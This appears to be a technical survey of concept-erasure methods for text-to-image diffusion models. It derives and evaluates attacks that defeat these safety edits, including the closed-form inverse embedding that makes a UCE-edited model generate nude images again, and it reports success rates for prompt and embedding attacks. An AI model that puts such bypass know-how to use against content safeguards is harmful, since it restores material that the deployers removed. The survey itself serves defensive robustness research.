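RECE builds on UCE, a closed-form edit from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*. UCE changes only the key and value matrices of cross-attention, about 2% of the denoiser's weights. Let $W_{\text{old}}$ be one of these matrices, $c$ the embedding of the target concept and $c^*$ the embedding of a harmless destination. The destination is a word such as "art" for a painter's style and the empty prompt for nudity. UCE looks for a new matrix $W$ that gives $c$ the output that $W_{\text{old}}$ gave $c^*$. In the form that RECE uses, it minimises

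$$\sum_{c\in E}\|Wc-W_{\text{old}}c^*\|_2^2+\lambda_1\sum_{p\in P}\|Wp-W_{\text{old}}p\|_2^2+\lambda_2\|W-W_{\text{old}}\|_F^2.$$

$E$ is the set of concepts to erase and $P$ is a set of concepts to preserve. The last term penalizes any change to the matrix. RECE sets both weights to 0.1.

The expression is quadratic in $W$, so it has a single minimum, where its derivative is zero. Collecting the terms that contain $W$ on one side gives

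$$W=W_{\text{old}}M,\qquad M=\Big(\sum_{E}c^*c^T+\lambda_1\sum_{P}pp^T+\lambda_2I\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}cc^T+\lambda_1\sum_{P}pp^T+\lambda_2I\Big)^{-1}.$$

$M$ contains only text embeddings, so it is the same for every layer. With one target and no preserved concepts, the solution simplifies to

$$W=W_{\text{old}}+\frac{W_{\text{old}}(c^*-c)\,c^T}{\|c\|^2+\lambda_2}.$$

This version moves the output for any other embedding $v$ in the direction $W_{\text{old}}(c^*-c)$ by an amount proportional to $c\cdot v$. The output moves nearly as far as it does for $c$ if $v$ points the same way as $c$, and not at all if $v$ is at right angles to $c$. The edit therefore covers terms closely related to the concept's name without any training, but it also disturbs unrelated concepts whose embeddings overlap with $c$.

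UCE can erase many concepts at once, but image quality drops sharply when there are too many. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists while preserving 900 others, the FID on everyday captions was 15.09, compared with 14.49 for the unedited model. When they erased 500, it rose to 72.40.

### Finding the embedding that still works

After UCE has sent "nudity" to the empty prompt, the word alone produces landscapes and other unrelated pictures. But Gong and colleagues suspected that a different vector could now do what the word used to do. They looked for an embedding $c'$ whose keys and values in the edited model match those of "nudity" in the original:

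$$c'=\arg\min_{v}\;\sum_i\big\|W_i^{\text{old}}c-W_i^{\text{new}}v\big\|^2,$$

where $i$ runs over all the key and value matrices. This is the inner attack. Setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives

$$c'=\Big(\sum_iW_i^{\text{new}\,T}W_i^{\text{new}}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_iW_i^{\text{new}\,T}W_i^{\text{old}}\Big)c.$$

Because $W_i^{\text{new}}=W_i^{\text{old}}M$ with the same $M$ for every edited matrix, this reduces to $c'=M^{-1}c$, provided the inverses exist. UCE in effect places one linear map in front of cross-attention layers that otherwise work as before, and $c'$ reverses that map. Given $c'$, the edited layers produce exactly the keys and values that "nudity" produced before the edit. When Gong and colleagues gave $c'$ to the edited model as its text embedding, it generated nude figures again.

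### A two-dimensional example

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and $W_{\text{old}}$ is the identity matrix, so each embedding is its own output. Let the concept be $(1,0)$, the destination $(0,1)$ and the penalty $\lambda_2=0.1$, with no preserved concepts. The formula gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\1&0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.09&0\\0.91&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

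The concept's embedding now produces $(0.09,0.91)$, which is close to the destination. But the edit leaves one eleventh of the concept in place, so an embedding with 11 in its first entry restores it to full strength. That entry also produces 10 units of the destination, which a second entry of −10 cancels. The derived embedding is therefore $c'=(11,-10)$, and $Wc'=(1,0)$, exactly the original output.

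RECE does not use this vector directly. It adds a penalty $\lambda\|c'\|^2$ to the attack's objective, and the solution becomes

$$c'=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_iW_i^{\text{new}\,T}W_i^{\text{new}}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_iW_i^{\text{new}\,T}W_i^{\text{old}}\Big)c.$$

In the example, the penalty has the following effect:

| $\lambda$ | Derived embedding $c'$ | Output of the edited matrix at $c'$ |
|---|---|---|
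| 0 | (11, −10) | (1, 0) |
| 0.001 | (9.0, −8.2) | (0.82, 0.01) |
| 0.1 | (0.50, −0.41) | (0.05, 0.04) |

The penalty shortens the vector but weakens the attack. With $\lambda=0.1$, the output contains only a twentieth of the concept, so the next edit erases a vector that barely evokes it. The attack weakens less in the real model, where Gong and colleagues' penalised vector still produced nude images.

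### Why RECE penalises long vectors

Gong and colleagues added the penalty because the model drew unrelated things badly after they erased the unpenalised $c'$. They justify it with a theorem about the disturbance $\|W_2d-W_1d\|^2$, where $d$ is the embedding of an unrelated concept and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are a matrix before and after one round of erasing $c'$. According to the theorem, the disturbance reaches its minimum of zero when $c'=0$. To prove it, they bound the disturbance by a product that contains $(c^*-c')c'^T$, which is zero if $c'$ is zero or equals the destination $c^*$. They aim for $c'=0$ because someone who continues an earlier edit may not know what destination it used.

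The theorem covers only the end point, and a shorter vector is not always safer on the way there. By the single-concept formula, the size of the next change to the matrix is

$$\frac{\|W_1(c^*-c')\|\,\|c'\|}{\|c'\|^2+\lambda_2}.$$

This is zero at $c'=0$ and can also be small when $c'$ is very long, because the denominator grows with the square of its length. In the two-dimensional example, erasing $(11,-10)$ changes the matrix by about 0.10, while erasing $(0.50,-0.41)$ changes it by about 1.20.

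The better argument for the penalty is the ablation on the real model. As Gong and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, the weights changed less, the CLIP score tended to rise, and images from everyday captions stayed closer to the original model's. The number of nude body parts did not rise steadily with $\lambda$, so the penalty seems to provide some of this protection without weakening erasure.

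Their tests on objects show that a weak penalty can reduce accuracy on other classes. They chose $\lambda$ separately for each class and used 0.001 for churches and garbage trucks, which UCE had not fully removed. A classifier then recognised garbage trucks in none of the images, down from 14.8% after UCE alone, but accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 78.7% to 65.4%. For churches, recognition fell from 8.4% to 2.0% with no loss on the other classes. The method gives no way to predict whether a weak penalty will harm the other classes.

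### The loop and when to stop it

The full procedure alternates the two formulas:

1. Apply the UCE edit to the concept.
2. Compute $c'$ from the original and the current matrices, with the penalty.
3. Apply the UCE edit again, this time sending $c'$ to the harmless destination.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

To choose the number of rounds for nudity, Gong and colleagues ran five and generated an image from each round's embedding $c'$ before erasing it. The first three images contained nudity and the last two did not. They settled on three rounds because erasing an embedding that no longer evokes nudity only damages the model.

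The clean image in the fourth round is weak evidence that the concept is gone. Each round multiplies the matrices by another map like $M$, and a product of invertible maps is invertible. If the software follows the formulas, the unpenalised attack would return a vector that restores the old keys and values exactly after any number of rounds. The fourth image was clean because the penalised attack could no longer find a strong enough vector.

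Erasing styles took only one round, but Gong and colleagues used two for a broader edit that erased eleven terms at once, including "hate" and "blood". After this edit, a classifier flagged 8.5% of the images generated from I2P prompts as inappropriate, compared with 15.6% for UCE and 35.6% for the unedited model. The team did not attack the edited model, so this result does not show whether RECE does better than RACE on concepts such as violence.

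### What RECE achieved on nudity

| | Unedited | ESD | UCE | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed body parts on I2P | 646 | 121 | 186 | 66 |
| Ring-A-Bell success | 83.10% | 69.72% | 33.10% | 13.38% |
| P4D success | not given | 63.38% | 80.28% | 64.79% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk success | not given | 66.20% | 79.58% | 65.49% |
| Editing time | none | 3,720 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 3.4 seconds |

RECE is about 1,100 times faster than ESD, leaves about half as many exposed body parts on ordinary prompts, and does little harm to everyday images. The Ring-A-Bell attack succeeded against RECE on 19 of 142 prompts, compared with 47 for UCE. Gong and colleagues had to reimplement the attack because its code was not yet public.

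The results differ under the two white-box attacks. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 93 prompts against RECE, 113 against UCE and 94 against ESD. RECE's three rounds of attack and erasure clearly improved on UCE, but only brought it level with ESD, which has no adversarial training. Concept Ablation, another fine-tuning method without an inner attack, matched RECE under UnlearnDiffAtk (65.49%) and did slightly better under P4D (60.56%). Gong and colleagues describe RECE as the most robust on average over the three attacks, at 47.89%, but that lead comes entirely from Ring-A-Bell. For styles, they show sample images under attack but give no success rates.

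*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* also gives RECE's Ring-A-Bell rate as 13.38%. But its figures for the other methods also match Gong and colleagues' table to the second decimal, so it probably reuses their results rather than confirming them independently.

### Why prompt attacks still succeed

RECE's inner attack produces one vector per round, so the finished nudity model has erased four vectors, including the one for the concept word itself. UnlearnDiffAtk fits a new prefix to every prompt, and the text encoder turns each attacked prompt into 77 vectors. RECE's edit shifts each of these according to its overlap with the erased vectors, so a prompt can still evoke nudity through several words that each overlap only slightly.

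Another limitation of the inner attack is that it searches only for a vector that reproduces the keys and values of the word "nudity", but a prompt can produce a nude image through other keys and values. Most I2P prompts never use the word, and the original model still generated nude images from them this way. CPE's inner attack has the same limitation.

Finally, the formula covers only the key and value matrices. It does not account for how the image features weigh the keys, how attention is divided among the 77 tokens, or what the remaining 98% of the denoiser does afterwards. UnlearnDiffAtk uses gradients through the whole denoiser and the text encoder, so it can exploit any way of generating the concept that the edit did not block.

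This probably explains why RECE does much better against Ring-A-Bell. That attack searches with a text encoder alone, so the embeddings it finds probably lie in the direction of the concept, where a linear edit has the most effect. UCE's rate under this attack is less than half of ESD's, which fits the same explanation because ESD for nudity leaves cross-attention unchanged.

All three of these attacks search for prompts. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) introduced the embedding attack CCE and tested it on UCE and other methods, with celebrities such as Brad Pitt as the erased concepts. Gong and colleagues did not test RECE against CCE.

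### The bias towards female nudity

RECE removes female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity. On the 4,703 I2P images, NudeNet counted body parts as follows:

| | Unedited | ESD | UCE | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female body parts | 204 | 15 | 37 | 8 |
| Male body parts | 56 | 13 | 27 | 10 |

RECE removed 96% of the female parts and 82% of the male ones. Gong and colleagues attribute the difference to the original model's association of "nudity" with women. They generated 60 images from the prompt "nudity" and found 89 female body parts and one male. The embedding $c$ therefore mostly represents female nudity, and so does any $c'$ derived from it.

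Most of the other methods Gong and colleagues tested have the same bias. UCE left nearly half of the male parts. The obvious remedy is to put several descriptions of nudity into $E$, since the formula allows any number of targets, but they did not try it. The counts also show how much a single word's embedding can miss, even on ordinary, non-adversarial prompts.

### Later closed-form edits

Researchers have since worked mainly on the damage that UCE does to other concepts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *SPEED* that, under mild assumptions, UCE's error on the preserved concepts cannot be zero. By the single-concept formula, the error is zero only if the preserved embedding is exactly orthogonal to the erased one, which is unlikely in practice. The errors add up as the list of erased concepts grows. After 100 celebrities were erased, a detector recognised 100 other celebrities in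 only 20.9% of images with UCE and 23.7% with RECE, compared with 89.7% before the edit.

SPEED avoids this by allowing only changes $\Delta W$ in the null space of the preserved set, meaning that $\Delta W p=0$ for every preserved embedding $p$. The outputs for those embeddings therefore stay exactly the same, and recognition of the other celebrities remained at 85.5%. A large preserved set leaves few directions free for erasure, so SPEED keeps only the concepts that the edit would disturb most and adds slight variations of them.

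Li and colleagues also added RECE's loop to SPEED and tested the result on nudity:

| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | MMA | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80% | 39% | 38% | 1.2 |
| RECE | 65% | 18% | 20% | 1.5 |
| SPEED | 75% | 20% | 24% | 3.6 |
| SPEED with RECE's loop | 45% | 0% | 1% | 4.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 21% | 0% | 0% | 15,860 |

The loop lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against SPEED by 30 percentage points for less than a second of extra computation. This is the best evidence that a closed-form inner attack adds robustness, although UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds less than half as often against AdvUnlearn. SPEED's lead over RECE is less certain. The UnlearnDiffAtk rates for UCE, RECE and AdvUnlearn all match earlier publications after rounding, so Li and colleagues may have copied them. If so, the comparison would favour SPEED, because Li and colleagues describe a NudeNet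 threshold of 0.6, while Gong and colleagues used 0.45 for their attacks.

*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines the null-space constraint with a computed replacement for the target embedding. The first projection finds this replacement, the nearest point to the target in a space spanned by harmless concepts. The second computes the smallest change that sends the target there without moving any preserved embedding. On ten object classes, a classifier recognised the erased class in 0.8% of images on average, compared with 7.8% for UCE, and accuracy on the other classes fell by 2.4 points instead of 6.7. The paper tests only objects and styles with ordinary prompts and has no adversarial test, even though finding RECE's $c'$ would take almost no computation, since it needs only the old and new matrices.

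Zhang and colleagues found that UCE's published code edits only the last token of a phrase. When it sent "golf ball" to "sphere", the token "golf" kept its old output, and the classifier still found golf balls in 56% of the images, even without an attack. They also found that preserved concepts change slightly despite the constraint, because a word's vector depends on its position and the words before it. This variation also limits erasure, since the edit removes one stored vector and users' prompts produce many others. In FLUX, they edited the layer that produces token embeddings, before position and context have any effect. The erased class then remained recognisable in 1.0% of images with double projections and 23.9% with UCE.

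Another approach removes directions from the matrices instead of redirecting them. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes CURE (2025), which builds a subspace from text embeddings of the concept and projects it out of the key and value matrices. A complete projection has no inverse, so the exact restoration that works against UCE would fail. An attack could still succeed with keys and values that only approximate the originals.

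Closed-form edits also weaken on larger models. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, note that the key and value matrices have 19 million weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in SD-XL, and that UCE spreads tiny changes over all of them. Their method, SPACE, adds a penalty on the absolute size of each weight. The penalized problem has no closed-form solution, so they repeat a simple update 1,000 times, still without running the denoiser. This sets 80% to 90% of the weights to zero and concentrates the edit in the rest.

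After SPACE erased Van Gogh's style from SD-XL, a CLIP-based measure still detected it in 72% of images, compared with 86% for UCE. But SPACE did more damage to a neighbouring style; detection of Picasso fell to 58% with SPACE and stayed at 98% with UCE. Novello and Tonello also report that SPACE resists adversarial prompts better than earlier closed-form methods. They attribute this to its sparse weights, since SPACE has no inner attack.

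## How strong must the attack inside training be?

An inner attack that searches harder should find more of the inputs that still bring the concept back, so training against it should leave fewer of them. But a harder search takes longer and can end on inputs that have little to do with the concept. Existing methods differ widely in how much they search. RECE solves one equation per round, while AdvUnlearn runs 30 gradient steps through the denoiser in each of its 1,000 rounds.

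### The choices an inner attack involves

The designer of an inner attack chooses which numbers the search may change, how far it may change them, which output from the edited model it targets, and how many steps it takes. Each step also needs a noisy latent and a noise level, and the search can use one random draw of these or average over many.

| Method | What the search changes | What it tries to reproduce | Steps per search |
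|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Every entry of the text embedding, by at most 0.1 | The noise in one latent | 10 |
| Receler | New vectors of any size, added to the text embedding | The original model's prediction for the concept | Several |
| AdvUnlearn | One token embedding in front of the concept's name | The original model's prediction for the concept | 30, or 1 in a fast version |
| AEGIS | A limited part of the concept's embedding | The original model's prediction for the concept | 1 per epoch, continuing from the last result |
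| S-GRACE | A prefix in front of the concept's name | The noise in one latent, while staying close to the concept | 10 |

CPE and RECE do not run the denoiser during the search, so they have no noise to average over.

### Thirty steps or one

In the AdvUnlearn paper, Zhang and colleagues tested how much the number of steps matters. Their fast version uses the single-step attack that Goodfellow's group introduced for image classifiers:

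$$\delta=\delta_0-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell_{\text{attack}}(\theta,c+\delta_0)\big).$$

Here $\delta_0$ is a random vector, and the plus sign means placing it in front of the concept's name. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry's gradient, so every entry moves by exactly $\alpha$.

| Nudity, text encoder | 30 steps | 1 step |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success (UnlearnDiffAtk) | 21.13% | 28.87% |
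| FID | 19.34 | 19.92 |
| Time per round | 78.57 seconds | 12.13 seconds |
| Time for 1,000 rounds | 21.8 hours | 3.4 hours |

The longer search takes about 18 more hours on one GPU and stops 11 more of the 142 attacks. That difference could be due to chance if the samples are treated as independent. It is also smaller than the effect of changing the weight on the retain set.

Zhang and colleagues write that an attack with $K$ steps makes training take nearly $K$ times as long, but their timings imply a smaller factor. If their 1-step and 30-step versions differ only in the number of steps, each step takes about 2.3 seconds and the rest of the training round about 9.8 seconds, so thirty steps make a round about eight times as long as it would be without an attack. By the same arithmetic, training with a ten-step attack would take about nine hours in total, but the paper does not test any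 length between 1 and 30 steps.

One step does surprisingly well. If $\alpha$ is as small as the 30-step search's step size of 0.001, the result stays close to the random starting vector. Much of the fast version's robustness might then come from training on random prefixes, and little from the search. Training with random prefixes and no search would test this.

A single step could also do more if each search continued from the previous one. *AEGIS* takes one signed step per epoch and keeps the result for the next, so the attacked prompt follows the model as it changes. The AdvUnlearn paper instead describes a fresh random start in every round. Eval-Learn, a software package for training and testing erasure methods, includes a reimplementation of *AdvUnlearn* whose default start, "latest", presumably reuses the previous result. It also defaults to five training rounds and a retain weight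 of 1.0, while the paper uses 1,000 rounds and 0.3 for nudity. Results from these defaults are therefore not results for the published method.

### Where the search looks

The position of the perturbation affected AdvUnlearn's robustness more than the number of attack steps did. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of attacking the concept's name during training: putting a new vector in front of it, replacing it with a new vector, and adding a perturbation to its token embeddings. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 21.13% of prompts with the prefix, 36.63% with the replacement, and 45.07% with the added perturbation, while FID stayed within 0.3 points. The gaps in attack success are too large to be due to chance.

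The prefix may have done best partly because UnlearnDiffAtk also puts its tokens in front of the prompt, so training with a prefix prepares the model for an attack at that position. The three options could rank differently in a test that inserted tokens elsewhere.

The allowed distance also affects the attack's success, at least for objects. When Kim and colleagues raised RACE's limit on the change to each entry from 0.05 to 0.2, the success rate of the ten-step attack rose from 70% to 90% for churches and from 60% to 88% for parachutes. Doubling the number of steps changed the rates for these two objects by at most eight percentage points, sometimes downwards. The limit hardly affected the rate for nudity. These figures measure the strength of the attack, and training against a stronger attack does not necessarily produce a more robust model.

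### Matching a prediction or fitting the noise

Among the attacks that run the denoiser, AdvUnlearn's matches the original model's prediction for the concept, while RACE's fits the noise itself.

Yin and colleagues describe the attacks of both AdvUnlearn and RACE as fitting the noise, which is correct for RACE but contradicts the formula in the AdvUnlearn paper. The rest of that paper is consistent with the formula, since Zhang and colleagues note that P4D uses the same loss as their inner attack and choose UnlearnDiffAtk as their main test because its loss is different. *AEGIS* also gives the matching form when it describes attacks of this kind. Eval-Learn's documentation lists the attack's steps, step size and position but not its loss. Unless the released code departs from the paper, Yin and colleagues' description of AdvUnlearn is wrong.

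The difference affects how many samples an attack needs. Let $\epsilon$ be the noise in the latent, $e$ the original model's prediction given the concept's name, and $p$ the edited model's prediction given the attacked input. Then

$$\|\epsilon-p\|^2=\|e-p\|^2+2(\epsilon-e)\cdot(e-p)+\|\epsilon-e\|^2.$$

The left side is the noise-fitting loss and the first term on the right is the matching loss. The last term does not depend on the attacked input. If the latents come from images of the concept and the original model is accurate, $e$ is the average of the noise that could have produced a given latent, so the middle term averages to zero. With enough samples, both losses therefore rank the attacked inputs in the same order.

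With one sample, the middle term does not vanish, so the search can lower the noise-fitting loss by fitting the accidental part of the noise, $\epsilon-e$, which is unrelated to the concept. The matching loss has no such term, although it still depends on which latent and noise level the search draws. Using few samples should therefore weaken RACE's kind of attack more than AdvUnlearn's.

### What happens with few samples

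Yin and colleagues examined this problem on models from which ESD had partly erased a concept. They searched for embeddings that restored the concept, using many samples ("full"), a few, or one. They generated images from the embeddings and used a CLIP score to measure how well the images matched the concept.

For nudity, the score fell from 26.16 with full sampling to 23.35 with a few samples. For Van Gogh's style, it fell only from 27.27 to 27.24. The images from single-sample searches also departed from the concept. An embedding can thus do well on the sample used to find it without producing the concept in general. The outer step then erases whatever that embedding produces, which wastes the update and may damage something unrelated.

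Their remedy is to keep the single sample, which is cheap, and add a second term to the search. In S-GRACE, the attack minimises

$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t)\|^2+\lambda\,D\big(T^*(c'),T^*(c)\big),$$

where $c'$ is the attacked prompt, $c$ is the concept's name, $T^*$ is the original text encoder and $D$ is small when its two outputs are similar. The first term looks for a prompt that makes the edited model draw the concept. The second rejects prompts whose meaning has moved too far away from it.

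Using the original encoder makes sense because S-GRACE, like AdvUnlearn, trains the text encoder. Erasure pushes the trained encoder's output for attacked prompts away from the concept, so that output becomes a poor measure of what a prompt originally meant.

The full method has four rounds. Each round finds eight attacked prompts, with ten steps per search, then updates the text encoder 50 times. The erasure loss compares only the encoder's outputs, so these updates do not run the denoiser. The loss moves the attacked prompts towards something similar but harmless. It also preserves words, supplied by GPT-4, that often appear alongside the concept.

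### How much the similarity term matters

Yin and colleagues varied $\lambda$ for nudity and tested each model with UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Attack success | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no similarity term) | 73.94% | 31.23 | 13.36 |
| 0.1 | 12.68% | 29.44 | 15.01 |
| 0.5 | 37.32% | 30.97 | 11.98 |

Without the similarity term, the attack succeeded on 105 of 142 prompts, about as often as it does against ESD. With a weight of 0.1, it succeeded on 18. With a weight of 0.5, it succeeded on 53, probably because a strong similarity term keeps the search close to the concept's name, where it finds little that ordinary erasure would miss. The two less robust models also had better CLIP scores and FID, as one would expect if training had changed them less.

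The differences are far too large to be due to chance, but Yin and colleagues chose 0.1 from only three values. They probably chose it using the same prompts as the final test, so 12.68% may be slightly optimistic.

RACE used a single-sample attack without a similarity term and still made ESD much more robust to UnlearnDiffAtk on nudity. But RACE runs thousands of searches, while S-GRACE has only 32 attacked prompts in total, so a bad prompt would hurt S-GRACE more.

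Doubling the number of prompts per round from 8 to 16 made almost no difference to S-GRACE. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 17 prompts instead of 18, and FID rose by about one point. Using Llama-3 instead of GPT-4 to supply the words to preserve, a change outside the attack, had a larger effect, raising the success rate to 23.94%, or 34 prompts.

The similarity term also helps less when the search already uses more samples. With a few samples for nudity, it raised the CLIP score only from 23.35 to 24.00, while a measure of how well the results cover the range of the concept fell from 0.597 to 0.588. The term seems to bring the embeddings closer to the concept's centre but reduce variety.

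Yin and colleagues describe this attack differently in the two versions of their paper. In the earlier version, each search starts from concept-related prompts written by a language model, and the similarity term uses the encoder being trained for the attacked prompt. In the later version, each search starts from a random prefix, the step size is a fifth as large, and the similarity term uses the original encoder throughout. Both versions report the same results for nudity, violence and illegal activity to the second decimal, so it is unclear which attack produced them.

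### The cost of the search

S-GRACE erases a concept in four minutes. Yin and colleagues timed it alongside the earlier methods:

| Method | Attacked embeddings | Time for attacks | Time for erasure | Attack time per embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 800 | 950 minutes | 220 minutes | 71 seconds |
| Receler | 500 | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 7 seconds |
| RACE | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 42 minutes | 2 seconds |
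| CPE | 608 | 20 minutes | 34 minutes | 2 seconds |
| S-GRACE | 32 | 1.2 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 2 seconds |

The last column divides the attack time by the number of embeddings. S-GRACE takes at least as long per embedding as RACE, so it saves time only by needing about a thirtieth as many embeddings. The table lists 800 embeddings for AdvUnlearn, although its paper describes 1,000 rounds. A warm-up period without attacks, which Eval-Learn includes as a setting, could explain the difference.

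Among the five methods compared here, the time spent searching for attacks during training is a poor predictor of robustness. AdvUnlearn spends by far the most time and is more robust to UnlearnDiffAtk than Receler, RACE and CPE. S-GRACE spends the least and has the lowest attack success rate, though its difference from AdvUnlearn is just short of statistical significance.

Yin and colleagues propose a better guide, which is how closely the attacked embeddings fit the concept. They wrote 200 prompts that produce nudity and measured the distance between the centre of these prompts and the centre of each method's attacked embeddings:

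| Method | Distance between centres | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| RACE | 188.26 | 47.00% |
| Receler | 188.04 | 42.25% |
| CPE | 137.51 | 30.28% |
| AdvUnlearn | 108.27 | 21.13% |
| S-GRACE | 22.80 | 12.68% |

The five methods fall in the same order in both columns, but they also differ in which weights they train and how they protect other concepts. S-GRACE's distance is short partly because its search rewards closeness to the concept.

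RACE's distance of 188 cannot come mainly from drift during the search. RACE moves each entry by at most 0.1, so the 768-entry average over tokens can move by at most $0.1\sqrt{768} \approx 2.8$. If the distances are on the same scale, nearly all of the 188 must come from the starting point. The word "nudity" would then lie far from the centre of the prompts that produce it, and RACE's search would be too short to cover the gap.

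### When the inner attack finds nothing

Near the end of training, the inner attack may stop producing the concept, which can mean that the model has forgotten it or that the search is too weak to find what remains of it. Yin and colleagues' results include both cases. They generated an image from each of S-GRACE's 32 attacked embeddings and measured how well it matched a short description of the concept.

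| Erased concept | CLIP score of the inner attack's images | UnlearnDiffAtk success on the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.66 | 12.68% |
| Picasso | 25.18 | 2% |
| Violence | 22.62 | 37.62% |
| Van Gogh | 21.07 | 0% |
| Illegal activity | 20.83 | 73.47% |
| Church | 20.22 | 4% |

Churches and illegal activity have nearly the same score but opposite outcomes. For churches and Van Gogh's style, the first two rounds removed almost all of the concept, so later searches had little left to find. For violence and illegal activity, every round of searches failed to find the concept, even the first, when the model could still draw it.

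S-GRACE barely improves on earlier methods for illegal activity. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 72 of 98 prompts against S-GRACE, compared with about 78 against RACE, a difference that could be due to chance. On violence, the attack's success rate fell from 68% to 37.62%, so even a search that strays from the concept can help.

Comparing the first round with later ones can help a developer tell the two cases apart. If the search never produces the concept, even from a model that still draws it, the search is failing. If it succeeds at first and then stops, the model may have improved, but a search with more samples could still succeed. For nudity, the embedding attack CCE brought the concept back from S-GRACE's finished model on 59.86% of prompts. Yin and colleagues attribute this to CCE using many more samples than their own search, which uses one.

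## What do STEREO and AEGIS change in the attack-and-erase loop?

STEREO uses the attack-and-erase loop only to collect attacked embeddings. It then discards the damaged model and erases all the embeddings from the original model in one run. AdvUnlearn, RACE and S-GRACE instead keep the model that the loop produces, so the finished model carries the damage from every round. AEGIS keeps the loop but searches for the surrogate during training, while most other methods fix it beforehand. Both STEREO and AEGIS train the denoiser.

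### STEREO's search stage

Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, run two rounds, each with an erasure followed by a search. The erasure takes 200 training steps with a variant of ESD's loss. Let $\theta^*$ be a frozen model and $\Delta(p)$ the direction in which a prompt $p$ moves its noise prediction away from the prediction for an empty prompt. STEREO splits this direction into a part parallel to the model's own prediction and a part at right angles to it, and rescales the parallel part, a technique that other researchers developed to reduce oversaturated colours:

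$$\Delta'(p)=\Delta_\perp(p)+\alpha\,\Delta_\parallel(p).$$

The erasure loss is then

$$\left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p,t)-\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,p,t)-(\eta-1)\Delta'(p)\big]\right\|_2^2.$$

In this stage, the frozen model is a copy of the current model rather than the original, so the second erasure builds on the damage from the first.

The search uses textual inversion, a technique for teaching a frozen model a new word from pictures. The original model first generates a set of pictures of the concept. The search then looks for a token embedding $v$ that makes the erased model $\theta_i$ predict the noise in those pictures correctly:

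$$v_i^*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb E\left[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta_i}(z_t,c_v,t)\|_2^2\right],$$

where $c_v$ is the text embedding of a prompt that contains the new token. Each search takes 3,000 steps and averages over pictures, noise samples and noise levels, while RACE takes ten steps on a single latent. The next erasure includes the embedding just found, which forces the second search to look elsewhere.

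Srivatsan and colleagues also tried erasing synonyms, which takes less compute. The CCE attack still got the model to generate churches, much as adding synonyms to RACE had done little to keep nudity erased.

### Erasing everything at once

The second stage starts again from the original weights and trains for 200 steps. The target for the noise prediction is

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)+(\eta-1)\Big[\Delta'(a)-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta'(p_i)\Big],$$

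where $\theta^*$ is now the original model, the $p_i$ are the $K=2$ attacked prompts and $a$ is an anchor prompt. With $\eta=2$, the factor in front of the bracket is 1. Each step picks a prompt $q$ at random from the concept's name and the attacked prompts, and minimises

$$\left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,q,t)-\hat\epsilon\right\|_2^2.$$

An anchor prompt places the target concept in a setting, such as "parachute in the sky". Its direction combines the parachute and the sky, so subtracting the parachute leaves roughly the sky as the surrogate. ESD's loss also pushes away from the concept but doesn't specify what to draw instead. GPT-4 wrote 200 anchors for each concept, and training uses a random one at each step. For Van Gogh, the anchors are titles of his paintings, so subtracting the style should leave the subject.

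On one GPU, the search stage took 34 minutes and the final erasure took 8. The 42-minute total was about the same as ESD's in the same test, and well below the 113 minutes for RACE and 147 for the fast version of AdvUnlearn.

### What each stage adds

Srivatsan and colleagues tested intermediate versions on nudity with 95 prompts. They also kept the searched embeddings but replaced the final loss with the ESD loss or the Concept Ablation loss, which trains the model to treat the target as a fixed harmless concept.

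| Model | Ring-A-Bell | CCE | FID | CLIP score (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90.52% | 94.73% | 14.13 | 31.33 |
| Search stage, first erasure | 71.57% | 89.47% | 13.37 | 30.98 |
| Search stage, final model | 0% | 54.73% | 50.32 | 22.76 |
| Restart with ESD's loss | 0% | 35.78% | 38.06 | 26.25 |
| Restart with Concept Ablation's loss | 10.52% | 86.31% | 19.85 | 29.93 |
| Restart with STEREO's loss | 2.10% | 4.21% | 15.70 | 30.23 |

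The search stage ruins the model, as its FID of 50 shows, and CCE still succeeds more than half the time. Restarting from the original weights does not solve the problem alone, since ESD's loss on the same embeddings gives an FID of 38. Concept Ablation's loss preserves quality better but gives almost no protection against CCE. (The paper prints STEREO's FID as 15.07 in this comparison and 15.70 everywhere else.)

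Two further tests varied the number of searched embeddings and the number of anchors:

| Searched embeddings | Anchors | CCE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 46.31% | 11.58 |
| 1 | 200 | 8.42% | 13.09 |
| 2 | 200 | 4.21% | 15.70 |
| 2 | 100 | 17.89% | 16.23 |
| 2 | 5 | 32.63% | 16.62 |
| 2 | 1 | 41.05% | 17.28 |

The first searched embedding reduced the number of prompts on which CCE succeeded from 44 to 8. The second reduced it to 4, a drop that could be due to chance, and raised FID by 2.6 points.

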